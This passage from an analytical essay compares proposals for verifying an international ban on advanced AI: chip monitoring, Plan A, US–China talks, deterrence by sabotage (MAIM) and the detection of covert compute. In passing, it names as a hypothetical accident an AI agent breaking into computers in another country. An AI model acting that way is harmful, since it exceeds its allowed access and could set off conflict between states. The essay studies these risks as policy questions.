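Small experiments are even harder to find. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. A covert team could therefore invent a method without attracting attention, although testing it at full scale would usually take far more chips. Scher proposes that inspectors at monitored sites check training code for unfamiliar methods, so that the team could not scale up its discovery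 there.

This check would not help if the team had a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult problem. A covert project now needs both chips and skilled people, and either could reveal it, but once AI can do the research, such a project may need only chips.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A would also put almost all the world's chips under joint American and Chinese monitoring, but it would let companies keep building data centres and training better models. The two governments would set a limit on how capable the models could be and raise it in both countries at the same time. In the scenario, they pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

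| | The Institute's ban | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Prohibited | Allowed at monitored sites, up to the agreed capability limit |
| New data centres | Allowed under monitoring | Encouraged, with joint control of chip sales |
| Research on algorithms | Broad bans on work towards superintelligence | Slower progress, with discoveries made public |
| Likely length | Possibly decades | About ten years |

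Plan A's openness reduces a company's reason to race for new algorithms, since it couldn't keep them to itself. But a covert project could read about the same discoveries. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* includes an exchange about a hidden project that finds a radically more efficient design. The reply is that such leaps have been rare, and that Plan A gives no special reason to expect more of them. That rarity is somewhat reassuring, but a single leap could be enough to defeat the plan.

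The plan moves faster than the ban partly because long agreements tend to fail. Astral Codex Ten cites the American–Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades before breaking down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely survived two years. If an AI agreement collapsed before anyone had made superintelligence safe, the race would start again.

Plan A's monitoring would cost relatively little. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of several billion dollars for the initial equipment, plus 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. They also report Kokotajlo's estimate of about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopted the plan.

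Critics fear that controls on chips would lead to surveillance of everyone's devices. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take 5–10% of the world's total, which nobody could organise secretly. That is a good reply for today's methods, but it would weaken if algorithms improved enough to make a few home computers useful, which the Institute's research ban is meant to prevent.

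### Talks between the United States and China

Both proposals depend on cooperation that has barely begun. After their summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to meet again in or by November. Neither statement as quoted mentions inspections or limits on training.

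In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had established their AI dialogue and were setting up the channel. He also expected them to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The channel would be most useful after an accident, for example if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. A state would be unlikely to use the channel to reveal its own covert programme. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed.

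The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods. This could save time later, since the governments would already have tested some of the methods. Neither country has yet agreed to give up anything.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary moratorium would hold, because armed forces want the very abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They think states can restrain one another without a treaty, through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each expects a devastating reply. Their argument can be put this way:

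1. If one state alone controlled superintelligence, it could dominate the others.
2. If it lost control of its AI, it would endanger everyone, including its rivals.
3. Rivals would therefore rather disable such a project than let it finish.
4. Large AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and sabotage.
5. States know this about one another.

Conclusion: a state will expect its bid for dominance to fail, so it will not make one.

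A rival would begin by spying on the developers. It might then secretly interfere with training, openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply, or bomb the site. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree in advance on what each step means and to build data centres far from cities.

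Deterrence of this kind requires states to learn a lot about one another. They must distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service and judge how close it is to automating AI research. They must also recognise an attack when it happens and work out who was responsible. Secrecy makes sabotage hard to recognise and attribute. Training also sometimes fails by itself, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as useful cover for an attacker. But if a state can't tell it has been sabotaged, it won't learn to hold back, and if it mistakes an ordinary fault for sabotage, it may retaliate against an innocent rival.

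#### False alarms

Outsiders can misread what a data centre is for, and even a low error rate could be dangerous if agencies watched many sites. Suppose that a state watches 20 large data centres and has a 2% chance each year of wrongly judging each one a bid for dominance. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

in one year: 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

in five years: 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

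Officials would presumably look for more evidence before they attacked, so most false alarms would not lead to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually do these inspections and report only whether a site was breaking the rules. Inspections would reduce mistakes, but they would need much of the same cooperation as the treaty that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

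#### Hardened sites

A state might try to protect its project by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that this would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. The site would be hard to cool or expand, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. Rivals could also act while it was being built, or threaten something else the state valued.

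This reply is strong for a single enormous data centre, but less convincing if the state can divide the work among many sites or keep copies of its models elsewhere. Researchers would also retain what they had learned after a missile destroyed their chips. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as a precedent, damaged roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. In a takeoff, a delay of several months might be enough for a rival to catch up, but the attacker would have to use the time well because the same method would probably not work twice.

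#### Escalation

An attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that clearly understood steps of escalation and a preference for cyberattacks would keep a dispute limited. Agreeing on these steps in advance would help with small attacks, but it would help less near the end of a race, when a state might believe it had only days to prevent permanent defeat. The threat to attack unrelated targets, meant for cases where AI sites are well protected, would also spread the conflict beyond AI.

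Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a way to buy time and don't expect it to last for decades. During that time, the fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept verification, so MAIM might lead to an agreement. It is also a likely way to enforce one, since Scher and colleagues would ultimately allow the coalition to disrupt a project that ignored sanctions.

### Why a government might prefer to race

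A ban has to stop every project that could become dangerous, whereas a government that races only has to stay ahead of the others. Suppose that there are 20 such projects and an agency has a 95% chance of finding each one. It has a 95% chance of finding the leader, but its chance of finding all 20 is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

This difference favours racing even if officials think a race is dangerous. They can also start one alone, with money and chips they already control, while a ban requires their rivals' consent. Cheating on a shared AI project might be easy. A reader in Grace's group credits Bostrom with the point that a country leaving such a project might need only some stolen drives, while one leaving a joint nuclear project would need its own reactor and fissile material.

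The comparison makes racing look better than it should, partly because the figure of 20 projects may be too high. It should include only projects with a realistic chance of producing dangerous AI. If that takes hundreds of thousands of chips, perhaps only a few states and companies qualify. With three projects, the chance of finding them all rises to about 86%. If a few home computers are enough, there could be thousands of projects, and no agency would find them all.

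Racing also has dangers that easier surveillance does not reduce. A government that races must win, keep control of its AI and avoid provoking an attack. If officials put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 10%, they should prefer a ban that leaves a 5% chance, even though the ban needs far more surveillance. They may still choose to race if they expect to get the benefits of winning while other countries share the risk.

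### Would a ban drive research underground?

There is some historical reason to expect that banning or attacking AI projects would push them into secrecy. The Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme, soon after it signed the treaty banning such weapons, and Iraq's nuclear work became more secretive after Israel bombed its reactor. A state that believed its rivals had stopped would also have more to gain from continuing in secret, because even slow progress would put it ahead.

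If frontier AI research were banned, most companies and researchers would probably not continue it in secret. Those that did would lose their investors, customers and legal access to chips, and might go to prison. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. The remaining work would be harder to see, because companies would no longer publish results or announce models.

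How long the ban stayed useful would depend on how much research survived. Take the earlier example of a group with 1,000 chips, waiting for a capability that takes 100,000 while the requirement falls threefold a year. If progress varies with the square root of research effort, a ban would lengthen the wait:

| Research effort after the ban | Time until 1,000 chips are enough |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.2 years |
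| 10% | 13 years |
| 1% | 42 years |

On these assumptions, a ban only on large training runs would fail within about four years, while one that also suppressed research might work for decades. These periods would be much shorter if the hidden group had AI that could do research, because arresting or deterring human researchers would then make less difference.

Advocates of a ban accept that it can't be permanent. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of the Institute's leading figures, concedes that researchers would probably find more efficient methods in time, or that someone would evade the monitoring. The hope is to use the delay to increase human intelligence through biotechnology, so that later researchers have a better chance of making superintelligence safe.

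### How large a violation would matter?

A project can break the proposed ban long before it becomes dangerous. With chips running at 30% of their maximum speed, hidden sites of different sizes could achieve the following in 100 days:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Operations | Compared with the prohibited level of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 × 10²² | 8% |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 times |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 50 times |
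| 500,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 times |

A site with 1,000 chips could train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. That would be a clear violation, but anyone can already download R1, so the secret model would add little danger unless its makers had much better methods. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could train a model with two or three times the computation used for GPT-4, still well below that used for the largest models of 2025. A covert project with 500,000 chips could use more computation than any of those models did in training.

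The progress of other projects matters as much as these totals. A hidden project with 500,000 chips would fall further behind under Plan A, because the open projects would keep growing, but under the Institute's ban it would soon be doing the largest training runs in the world. Governments that adopted the stricter ban would therefore have to find smaller sites, and find them sooner, than governments that let monitored projects advance.
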